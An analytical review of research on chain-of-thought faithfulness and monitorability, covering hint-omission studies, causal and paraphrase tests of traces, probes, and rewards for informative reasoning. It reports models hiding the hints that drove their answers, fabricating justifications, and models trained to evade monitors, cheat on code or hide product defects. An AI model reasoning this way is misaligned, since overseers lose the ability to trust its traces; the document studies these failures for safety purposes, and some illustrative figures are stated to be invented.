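A model's written reasoning can leave out something that influenced its answer. In a 2023 study, researchers gave models prompts with example multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position in a new question, even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. In their written reasoning, the models gave other reasons for the choice and never mentioned the pattern.

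In other cases, the text contains a step that the model evidently didn't use. For a right triangle with shorter sides of 5 and 12, a model may write that the longest side is 16, then calculate the perimeter with the correct value of 13 without mentioning the change. A reader following the trace would expect a perimeter of 33, but the model answers 30.

Barez and colleagues think the design of these networks makes such mismatches likely. A network may recognise 24 ÷ 3 as a memorised fact, find it in a multiplication table and calculate it, all in parallel. The text gives one line of reasoning at a time, so it can describe at most one of these routes. Their evidence for parallel routes comes mainly from small models, and they accept that a useful explanation doesn't need to match the internal computation step for step. The problem is serious only if the text leaves out a route that affected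 the answer.

They also distinguish a causal trace, in which changing the steps changes the answer, from a faithful one. A causal trace may be incomplete, but they think it still gives "partial transparency" because the steps shown at least contributed to the answer. This is too generous because it assumes that the model reads the steps as we do. Every address in Otto's coded notebook would help determine where he goes, but a friend who took the addresses literally would go to the wrong street each time.

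### Hints that go unmentioned

Researchers can't easily tell what a trace has left out unless they know something that influenced the answer. In 2025, Anthropic created a known influence by adding hints to multiple-choice questions for two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Some hints were correct and others were deliberately wrong. One kind attributed an answer to a Stanford professor, and another hid an answer in what looked like data about the question. In a third kind, the researchers told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to a system, gave it an answer and left it to decide whether to use that answer.

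The researchers first checked that the models were using the hints, then counted how often the traces mentioned them. Claude's traces did so 25% of the time on average and R1's 39%. For the group of hints that included unauthorised access, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Traces that left out the hint were substantially longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

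The researchers then trained Claude on difficult mathematics and programming, hoping that if it relied more on its trace, it would also disclose more. The mention rate rose at first, by 63% in relative terms on one set of questions and 41% on another, but levelled off at 28% and 20%. In a further experiment, they rewarded models for choosing the wrong answers that the hints suggested. The models learned to do this more than 99% of the time, but in most test settings they mentioned it in less than 2% of their traces. They often justified the wrong answer instead.

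A trace that omits the professor's hint could still contain sentences that later passes use in their ordinary sense, so the omission doesn't show that the model uses its words in an unusual one. When Macar and colleagues pasted openings of such traces after questions without the hint, longer openings usually made the hinted answer more common. A made-up justification may therefore help produce the answer, but it misleads the reader because it leaves out why the model was arguing for that answer.

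Anthropic notes that these questions were too easy to require a trace, and that a model might be unable to avoid mentioning its real reasons on harder ones. The two models in the study are also old now. Later results are more mixed. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave misleading hints to 12 open-weight reasoning models and collected 10,506 cases in which a model followed the hint to a wrong answer. In 55.4% of these cases, words related to the hint appeared in the trace but not in the answer the user would see. They were missing from both in only 11.8%.

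This figure isn't comparable with the much lower 25% and 39%, because Young searched for keywords, and a trace that dismisses the professor's opinion contains the same keywords as one that accepts it. The results are better evidence of how traces differ from answers. Someone who read only the answers would have missed most of the mentions. The gap ranged from 19.6% of cases for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash.

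*Unspoken Hints* (2025) describes a similar study that used both correct and incorrect hints and classed unmentioned use of either as unfaithful. The results for correct hints are harder to interpret, because a model that gives the right answer without mentioning the hint may have worked out the answer itself, in which case the trace omits nothing that mattered. A wrong answer that matches a wrong hint is much less likely to be a coincidence.

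Asking a model about its answer afterwards is a poor substitute for reading its trace. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted reasoning into models' traces, which changed their answers, and then asked the models about those answers. The models rarely mentioned the inserted reasoning. Even Qwen3-235B, which was fairly open about plausible insertions, disclosed insertions only 17.9% of the time when they were extreme and obviously responsible for the new answer.

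### Thinking aloud

There is also reason to expect traces to be informative. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers describes a goal he calls thought logging, which is to keep a running record of what an AI system believes, wants and supposes. Traces are attractive for this because they already consist of sentences, which can distinguish a goal of killing humans from a goal of avoiding killing them. Other methods can detect which concepts are active in a network, but "kill" and "humans" could both be active in either case.

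Chalmers observes that when people think aloud, their words often, but not always, give some insight into their reasoning. The comparison is helpful, but we can learn from people's words partly because we have independent reasons to think they mean what we mean by them. Whether a model does is the point in dispute. The comparison also gives us no reason to expect a model's scratchpad to be complete, since people who talk through a problem leave out a great deal.

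Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that on hard tasks a model must do some of its reasoning in text. A result from a high layer can go through the lower layers again only as a token, so any sufficiently long series of dependent steps must pass through the trace at some point. The researchers expect many of the most dangerous things an AI system could do, such as sabotage that avoids detection, to need reasoning of this length.

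They can conclude from the architecture only that some of the information is in the tokens, and they admit that a model could give those tokens "completely different meanings". So they also appeal to what they call a natural language prior, a strong tendency, acquired in early training, to use words as people do. They conclude that people can understand such a trace "by default".

The argument also needs the premise that a scratchpad used in reasoning describes that reasoning when read literally. This is a claim about current models, not a guarantee, and there is some evidence for it. Models that cheat on tests or sabotage a task often write things like "Let's hack" first, and a monitor that takes those words literally catches misbehaviour that it would miss from the actions alone. If the words had some other meaning in the model's reasoning, it would be surprising for a literal reading to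 predict its behaviour so well. But a good prediction doesn't show that the words contributed to the behaviour, since a common cause could produce both. Korbak and colleagues also say it is unclear how much of this success comes from tasks that require a written trace and how much from a tendency to write one even when the task doesn't require it.

They expect this tendency to be fragile. Longer training on outcome rewards could make traces drift from readable English, and rewarding traces for looking good could make them less accurate. The argument from hard tasks is weaker now than in 2025, because recent models can do more without written steps. Even when a task requires a trace, the model may write down only the harmless part of its reasoning.

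*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues that most safety analyses don't need a complete account of every step. It treats a trace as a tool for memory and planning rather than as a narrative. This is close to the idea of tokens as state, but METR's researchers are more optimistic about what people can learn from a trace. Their optimism is justified to the extent that a model uses the tool in ways we can recognise.

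### Three tests of meaning

Experiments could supply the missing premise for a particular step. If a model uses the step for what it means to a reader, paraphrasing the step should not change the answer, and changing its meaning should change the answer in the way the new meaning predicts. The network should also be using the concepts that the step names. The table shows the results we would expect from three ways of treating a step. It is a proposal and is not taken from any one study.

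| The model's treatment of the step | Paraphrase | Change of meaning | Concepts inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses it as a reader would | Same answer | The answer changes as predicted | The answer depends on the concept named |
| Uses it as a private code | The answer may change | The answer changes in some other way | The answer depends on a different concept |
| Ignores it | Same answer | Same answer | The concept named may be there or not |

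Passing a paraphrase test alone proves little, since a model that ignores the step will also pass. The test can also miss a code in which "24" stands for 14, because "twenty-four" can stand for 14 just as well.

The function that adds ten shows what the second test can detect. When its page reads 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, changing the 24 to 25 changes its answer from 42 to 44, so the function is using the page. The formula multiplies the first number by the fifth, the second by the fourth, and so on, then adds the products. A reader who knew the formula and took the page literally would predict 275 + 165 + 144 + 165 + 275, or 1,024, which is far from 44.

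Researchers have run parts of these tests on language models. Lanham and colleagues found in 2023 that paraphrasing traces made little difference to the answers. Von Recum and colleagues found that paraphrasing lowered accuracy, but apparently because it removed expressions of doubt, not because it broke a hidden code. Barez and colleagues warn that a paraphrase may be unlike anything the model would write, which makes a change in the answer hard to interpret.

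To test whether a statement's meaning matters, Barez and colleagues suggest replacing it with its opposite. They say the statement was irrelevant if the answer stays the same. The test is more informative when the changed statement implies a specific new answer. For example, when Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane changed "Drono" to "Sarpo" in Qwen3-4B's trace, the model usually gave the answer that follows from "Sarpo". It is hard to see how it could do so without treating "Sarpo" as a name for Sarpo. This is good evidence of shared meaning for names in a simple lookup task. A phrase like "I need to reconsider this approach" gives a much vaguer prediction, though we would at least expect the model to do something different afterwards.

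### Looking for the concepts inside

The third test requires a way to recognise a concept in a network's vectors. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, used a sparse autoencoder. This is an additional network that translates a vector into a short list of active features from among many thousands. Each feature tends to correspond to a single recognisable concept, such as cultural heritage or academic terminology. They tested five open-weight models with up to 9 billion parameters on school mathematics, logic and science questions.

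Each model answered every question twice, once directly and once after writing a trace. The researchers listed the features that were active at the answer position each time and kept those that appeared on both lists. They then removed these shared features from the vector behind the direct answer and measured how far the probability of that answer fell:

$$\Delta p = P(\hat{y} \mid r) - P(\hat{y} \mid r')$$

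Here $\hat{y}$ is the answer, $r$ is the original vector and $r'$ is the vector without the shared features. For instance, if the probability fell from 0.80 to 0.35, $\Delta p$ would be 0.45.

Removing the shared features lowered the probability almost as much as removing the same number of the most active features. Removing random features from the rest of the list had almost no effect. The direct answer therefore depended heavily on concepts that were also active after the trace. But the amount of overlap did not predict the size of the effect well. Cases with above-median overlap were only about 8% more likely than cases in general to have an above-median effect, so finding the same concepts both times isn't enough to show how much the answer depends on them.

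The researchers compared the features with the words of the trace in individual examples. In one example, the question was about the decline of Chinese folk art. Some of the important features, such as one for cultural heritage, matched what the model had written. But the trace left out some features that strongly affected the answer, and some of what it did include matched none of the most active features.

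This falls well short of showing that models use their written words as we read them. The main measurement removes features from an answer that the model gave without any trace, so it can't show that a trace did anything. The researchers repeated the removal after a trace and again found large effects, but features at the answer position could have come from the question. They also included only cases where the model gave the same answer with and without a trace, where the trace is least likely to have mattered. Chalmers's point about concepts applies here too, since a feature for folk art could be active whether the model accepts or rejects the claim that folk art needs rescuing.

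Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane came closer to the third test when they left "Drono" on the page and swapped only the vectors at that position. This also usually produced the answer that follows from "Sarpo". The network's computation at a name's position usually led to the same next step that a reader would take from that name. The result covers only one written name at a time, in a fixed format.

### A report that caused nothing

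A trace can accurately describe how a model reached an answer without contributing to that answer, although the discussion so far has assumed otherwise. A flight recorder accurately records a plane's altitude, and the plane would fly the same way without it. Likewise, a model that had worked out 29 + 57 before writing anything could correctly describe its method in a trace that had no effect on the answer. Wang and colleagues found that a model's direct answer and its answer after a trace depended on many of the same concepts, which suggests how this could happen.

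But something has to keep an idle report accurate. A flight recorder is accurate because engineers connect it to the plane's instruments and test it. A trace that has no effect on the answer has no such connection unless training provides one. Rewarding the answer won't provide it, because the reward is the same whether the trace's description is true or false. Chalmers makes a related point about systems that don't use a trace to reason. Developers could try to train such a system to report its internal states accurately, but they would first need another way of knowing what those states are.

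Integration gives at least some protection against error. If later passes use a written carry the way a human reader would, a wrong carry will tend to produce a wrong answer, and training will discourage it. This is a reason to expect accurate intermediate results, but not to expect the model to mention a hint or a second method, since leaving those out doesn't make the answer wrong.

Integration also has a disadvantage. Levy and colleagues point out that the same tokens must then serve as both state and explanation. The next pass may need repetition or shorthand that confuses a reader, and a clear narrative may leave out what the next pass needs. An idle report doesn't have this conflict, so developers could train it for accuracy alone if they could measure accuracy.

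An inaccurate description of the process can still be useful. Barez and colleagues discuss the view that a medical model may reach a diagnosis by copying from similar cases and then justify it with textbook knowledge. A doctor can check that justification against the patient's symptoms to learn whether the diagnosis is sound. But she would learn nothing about the similar cases, so she could not tell which future patients the model is likely to misdiagnose.

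## The criteria applied together to four cases

A trace can meet some of Clark and Chalmers's conditions and fail others, so researchers who run every test still have to decide whether the trace counts as part of the model's reasoning. The table adapts the conditions to a trace and adds a last row on how people can read it.

| Criterion | What researchers measure | A pass | What a failure shows | What a pass leaves undecided |
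|---|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | Whether later passes can attend to a step, and do | The step is in context and gets attention | Later passes did not use the step directly | Whether the step changed anything |
| Reliance | Success with the trace, with filler of equal length, and with an immediate answer | Only the real trace brings success | The model has another way to the answer | Which parts of the trace it used |
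| Automatic endorsement | The share of steps carried forward without rechecking | High for sound steps | The model rechecks, recomputes or ignores its steps | Whether the steps are true |
| Prior endorsement | Who wrote the step | The model wrote it on this occasion | Someone else supplied it | Whether the model used it |
| Causal coupling | The answer after a change to the trace, with the question fixed | The answer changes as the new text predicts | The text had no effect, unless a copy or a correction hid it | Whether the trace mentions everything that mattered |
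| Shared meaning | The effect of paraphrases and of changes in meaning | Only changes in meaning matter | A literal reading would mislead | Whether the trace omits other influences |

Unless a named study supplies them, all figures in the four cases below are invented.

### A multiplication too long to do unaided

A model multiplies two eight-digit numbers. To show that it can't do this without written steps, researchers have to prevent it from writing them, because a model may do so even when asked for only the answer. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) compares asking for only the answer with a stricter condition, in which the model's reply already begins with the opening of an answer box and the model can add at most 16 tokens. The numbers must also be long, because Baherwani and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-397B could get 90.6% of four-digit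 products right without written steps.

Suppose the model answers multiplication problems correctly 98 times out of 100 with a trace, twice with filler, and never when it answers immediately. The researchers then keep each question but swap in the trace from a different problem, and the model gives the other problem's product 93 times. When they change both the question and the trace, it gives the new product 98 times. About 95% of the effect therefore passes through the text of the trace.

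People can also read this trace as the process, though it doesn't show how the network found each digit. If adding 7 to a partial product raises the total by exactly 7, the model is using the written digits for their numerical values.

Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues ran a similar test on two-digit multiplication in *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026). They changed a partial product by up to 9 and checked whether the total changed to match. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier applied to the network's internal vectors, to predict the outcome. For Qwen3-8B, 23.6% of traces added up correctly even though the probe indicated that the model had recalled the total instead of adding. That figure may be too high, because the researchers counted every total that didn't change to match as recall, and some could have been corrections or addition errors. In any case, a model is much less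 likely to have memorised an eight-digit product.

### A fact the model knows before it starts

A model asked which planet is closest to the Sun writes out the distances of Mercury and Venus, compares them and answers "Mercury". It is right 99 times out of 100 with this trace, with filler text in its place, or with neither. When researchers swap the two distances in the trace, it still answers "Mercury" 99 times out of 100. The trace didn't affect the answer, so a reader can use the distances to check the answer but not to learn how the model reached it.

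Real models often behave like this on easy questions. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared what a probe could predict from a model's internal vectors with what another language model could infer from the words written so far. On general-knowledge questions, the probe could predict DeepSeek-R1's final answer long before the other model could infer it from the text. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could sometimes predict, before a model had written any reasoning, whether it would use a tool. When they pushed the internal vectors towards the opposite decision, the model's behaviour flipped in 7–79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark, and the model often justified the new choice in its trace.

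An early prediction doesn't prove that the trace is unused, because later text could still change that prediction. Swapping the distances gives better evidence.

### A hint that the trace leaves out

A multiple-choice question includes a remark that a professor favours option C, which is the wrong answer. The model chooses C, and its trace gives other reasons for the choice without mentioning the professor.

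Suppose the model chooses C 10% of the time without the hint and 90% with it. When researchers remove the hint but paste in a trace that the model wrote with the hint present, it chooses C 60% of the time. The trace therefore accounts for 50 of the 80 percentage points, or about 63% of the hint's effect. It influences the answer, but people can't read it as an account of how the model reached that answer, because it leaves out the hint.

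A different test seems to give the opposite result. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-1.7B ethical questions with and without a cue suggesting an answer. They cut each trace after every step and had the model continue 50 times from each point. They called a step consequential if it clearly changed the chance of reaching the trace's own final answer by more than 10 percentage points. At least one step was consequential in 58% of traces without the cue and 15% of traces with it.

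Most of the cued traces therefore look idle. However, the cue stayed in the prompt, so the model could take the answer from it again wherever the researchers cut the trace. A trace that adds nothing while the cue is present may still carry the cued answer once the cue is removed.

### A proof with a mistake in the middle

A model is proving a hard theorem. Early in its trace, it states a lemma for every whole number *n*. Much later, it finds that the lemma fails for *n* = 2, replaces it with a weaker one, and completes the proof.

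Suppose the model finds a valid proof in 60 of 100 attempts with a trace and in none with filler. Researchers then cut this trace at two points and let the model continue 100 times from each. They get 35 valid proofs when they cut just before the model corrects the mistake and 80 when they cut just after. The model's success therefore depends on the content of the trace, and the correction is an important part of that content. Du and colleagues found a real sentence of this kind in a geometry problem. A sentence expressing doubt about the coordinates of one point raised the chance of a correct final answer from about 52% to 94%.

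A reader can take this trace as a record of which lemmas the model tried and which it built on if changing the weaker lemma also changes what follows. The trace may not show why the model tried *n* = 2.

Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost exclusively in responses where the probe also showed large shifts in the predicted answer. This is some support for taking such corrections seriously. But their results were inconsistent on whether the shifts happened at the same step as the corrections, so this is weak evidence about any particular "wait".

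### Three ways to combine the results

The next table gives each case invented scores from 0 to 1. Reliance is the share of the model's usual answers that disappear when filler replaces the trace. The reliance score for the hint case assumes that the model chooses C 50% of the time with filler. Endorsement is the share of steps that the model carries forward without rechecking, and coupling is the share of the effect that passes through the trace.

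| | Multiplication | Planet | Hint | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reliance | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| Automatic endorsement | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| Prior endorsement | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Causal coupling | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| **Rule: all at least 0.5** | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| **Rule: average** | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
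| **Rule: coupling first** | Did the work | Did none | Did part | Did the work |

A rule that requires every score to pass rejects the proof because the model rechecks its steps, even though writing helps the model enormously here. Researchers could adopt the weaker version of endorsement, which allows corrections, but the rule would still reject the hint trace. The model can often reach C without the trace, even though most of the hint's effect passed through the text.

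An average has the opposite fault, because it gives the planet trace 0.40 for being in context and being the model's own work, though neither made any difference. If researchers judged endorsement by how rarely the model expresses doubt, the planet trace might score 0.95 on that criterion, raising its average to 0.59. Different weights would help, but Clark and Chalmers don't say what they should be.

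A geometric mean is stricter, since a zero on one criterion makes the whole score zero. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) uses one to measure how well an observer can follow a trace, taking the square root of the product of its legibility and coverage scores. A geometric mean of the five criteria here would give the planet trace a zero, but it would still lower the proof's score for catching a mistake.

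The better approach starts with causal coupling and uses the other results to interpret it. Availability is a precondition. Reliance shows whether the model had another way to reach the answer, endorsement shows whether the model copied or checked the steps, and prior endorsement shows whose work the steps were. This approach does require experiments on the model, in which researchers change every copy of a repeated result.

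It also shows when signs conflict, which averaging them would hide. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that when an observer can learn more from a trace, there is often less attention from the answer to the trace.

### A model, a task, a trace or a step

Whether a model's scratchpad counts as part of its reasoning can depend on the task, so a verdict on the whole model would be too broad. Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the probe's accuracy and the outside reader's accuracy rose over the course of a trace, with a score of 0 meaning that they rose at the same rate. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on easy general-knowledge questions and 0.012 on hard graduate-level science questions, so its words kept pace with its internal progress only on the hard ones.

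A verdict on a whole task would also be too broad, because results can differ between models on the same task. On the same general-knowledge questions, the probe could predict the full-sized DeepSeek-R1's answers early in the trace. For a related model with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved mostly in the second half. Anwar and colleagues applied Du and colleagues' method to another model, gpt-oss-20b, using the same collection of ethical questions. Consequential steps appeared in 15% of its traces without a cue and 24% with one. The samples were small, but they show no sign of the steep fall that Du and colleagues found.

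Single steps are too narrow for a different reason. In Qwen3-1.7B's traces on mathematics problems, with its reasoning mode off, only 1.8% of steps were consequential. But Du and colleagues point out that a step can be logically necessary and still add nothing by their measure. If a model would evaluate a logical expression correctly from any point, writing down one part of the expression doesn't improve its chances, though writing the wrong value there might make the answer wrong. Nearly every digit of the long multiplication is like this. The verdict on a step depends on whether we compare it with what the model would otherwise have written or with a different value.

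The verdict therefore applies to a single trace, for one answer and one specified change, such as adding the hint. A trace can count even if only its early part affected the answer. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) reports that, even on harder benchmarks, models wrote roughly 32–67% of their reasoning tokens after their predicted answer had changed for the last time. Rates across many traces still help predict what a model will do on similar questions, and tests of single steps help locate the part of a trace that mattered.

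### When a sign becomes a training target

Developers could train models to do well on these tests. In some runs, Yu and colleagues added a reward for traces whose removal changes the answer. In others, they added a reward for traces that let another model work out the answer without seeing the question. Each reward generally raised both measures, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could earn the second reward by repeating the question in its trace, so the researchers also scored traces with any restatement of the question removed, and the gains remained.

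Anwar and colleagues reward traces for being informative about the model's output. For each prompt $x$, the model writes several traces $z_1, \dots, z_n$, each followed by an output. The reward for trace $z_i$ with output $o_i$ is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\log \pi(o_i \mid x, z_i) - \log \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\pi(o_i \mid x, z_k)\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives the output and $|o_i|$ is the output's length in tokens. Suppose an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.2 after each of three others. The average is 0.35, and the bracket comes to log(0.8/0.35), or about 0.83. If the probability were 0.8 after all four traces, the reward would be zero. The reward can therefore do little for the planet question, where the model gives the same answer whatever it writes.

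The researchers cap the reward for traces that are already informative, so training concentrates on the least informative ones. They also penalise changes in what the model outputs after a given trace, which discourages private codes. They don't use labels for good and bad behaviour or feedback from a monitor (another model that reads the traces). The table shows some of the results.

| Setting | Model | Measure | Before | After |
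|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, after training for short traces | gpt-oss-120b | Legibility and coverage, from 0 to 4 | 3.48 | 3.66 |
| Programming, after training to evade a monitor | Qwen2.5-7B | Cheating programs that a monitor catches | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Customer support, after training to hide product defects | gpt-oss-120b | False denials that a monitor catches | 39.5% | 93.1% |
| Harmful requests | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | A monitor's balanced accuracy in predicting whether the reply is safe | 63.8% | 74.6% |

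The researchers had deliberately made the first three models harder to monitor. Longer traces don't explain the programming result, because a model rewarded only for length wrote traces about as long, but the monitor caught just 3.9% of its cheating.

Training also raised the share of correct programs from 11.2% to 48.6%. When the researchers gave the retrained model's traces to the network as it was before retraining, it wrote correct programs 47.6% of the time, compared with 12.0% using its own traces. The retrained network reached 48.2% with the same traces. This is strong evidence that the new traces caused almost all of the improvement, and that retraining barely changed how the network turned a trace into a program.

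Anwar and colleagues used Yu and colleagues' measure of how much the answer depends on the trace. It rose sixfold in programming and nearly threefold in customer support, but didn't improve on the benchmarks of harmful requests. The monitor still predicted the replies to harmful requests better, partly because the model less often wrote a plan to comply and then didn't carry it out. These traces therefore became better evidence about the answer, even though the answer didn't depend on them more.

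The reward can't distinguish these outcomes. On 50 science questions, the retrained model's own reasoning scored 100.1 thousandths of a unit per output token. Replacing the reasoning with the bare answer scored 102.7, which is no real difference given the margins of error. Anwar and colleagues reasonably point out that keeping the reasoning and adding the answer scored slightly higher, at 105.1, so a model gets no extra reward for dropping its reasoning. When they removed copied answers from the programming traces, the monitor's catch rate fell only from 37.4% to 35.6%.

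But a scratchpad that contains only the answer would probably pass a test of causal coupling too, since changing that answer would tend to change the output. The model would have done the work before writing it. Replacing the scratchpad with filler would reveal this, because the model would do just as well. Coupling therefore needs the support of reliance, which is shown when the model does worse without the trace.

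The group's earlier paper, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), proves that a trace must carry information about the output to help a monitor, but that this information isn't enough. It also notes that an explanation of an answer already chosen can supply this information. In one experiment, the researchers told gpt-oss-120b that the evaluator rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable. The share of traces with at least two copies of the answer rose from 3.8% to 55.1%, and the estimated information rose by about a quarter. They consider the effect minor, and another model found explicit attempts to exploit the reward in only about 1% of traces. Still, the copying is a clear sign that a model can adapt to the measure.

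Hong and colleagues rewarded models when their traces matched the strategy that a probe found inside the network, and the effect differed by task. In multiplication, the models changed how they reasoned and began adding the partial products they had written. With hints and factual questions, they mostly kept the same internal strategy and changed how they reported it. A model trained this way might start to mention the professor, which would make its trace more faithful but no better integrated.

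Jia and colleagues aim at integration more directly by changing the structure of training instead of the reward, so that more of the prompt's influence on the answer goes through the trace. With any of these methods, a higher score on the trained measure is weak evidence that the answer depends more on the trace. Developers would learn more from a test they had kept out of training, such as giving the model a trace from a different problem and checking whether its answer follows that trace.
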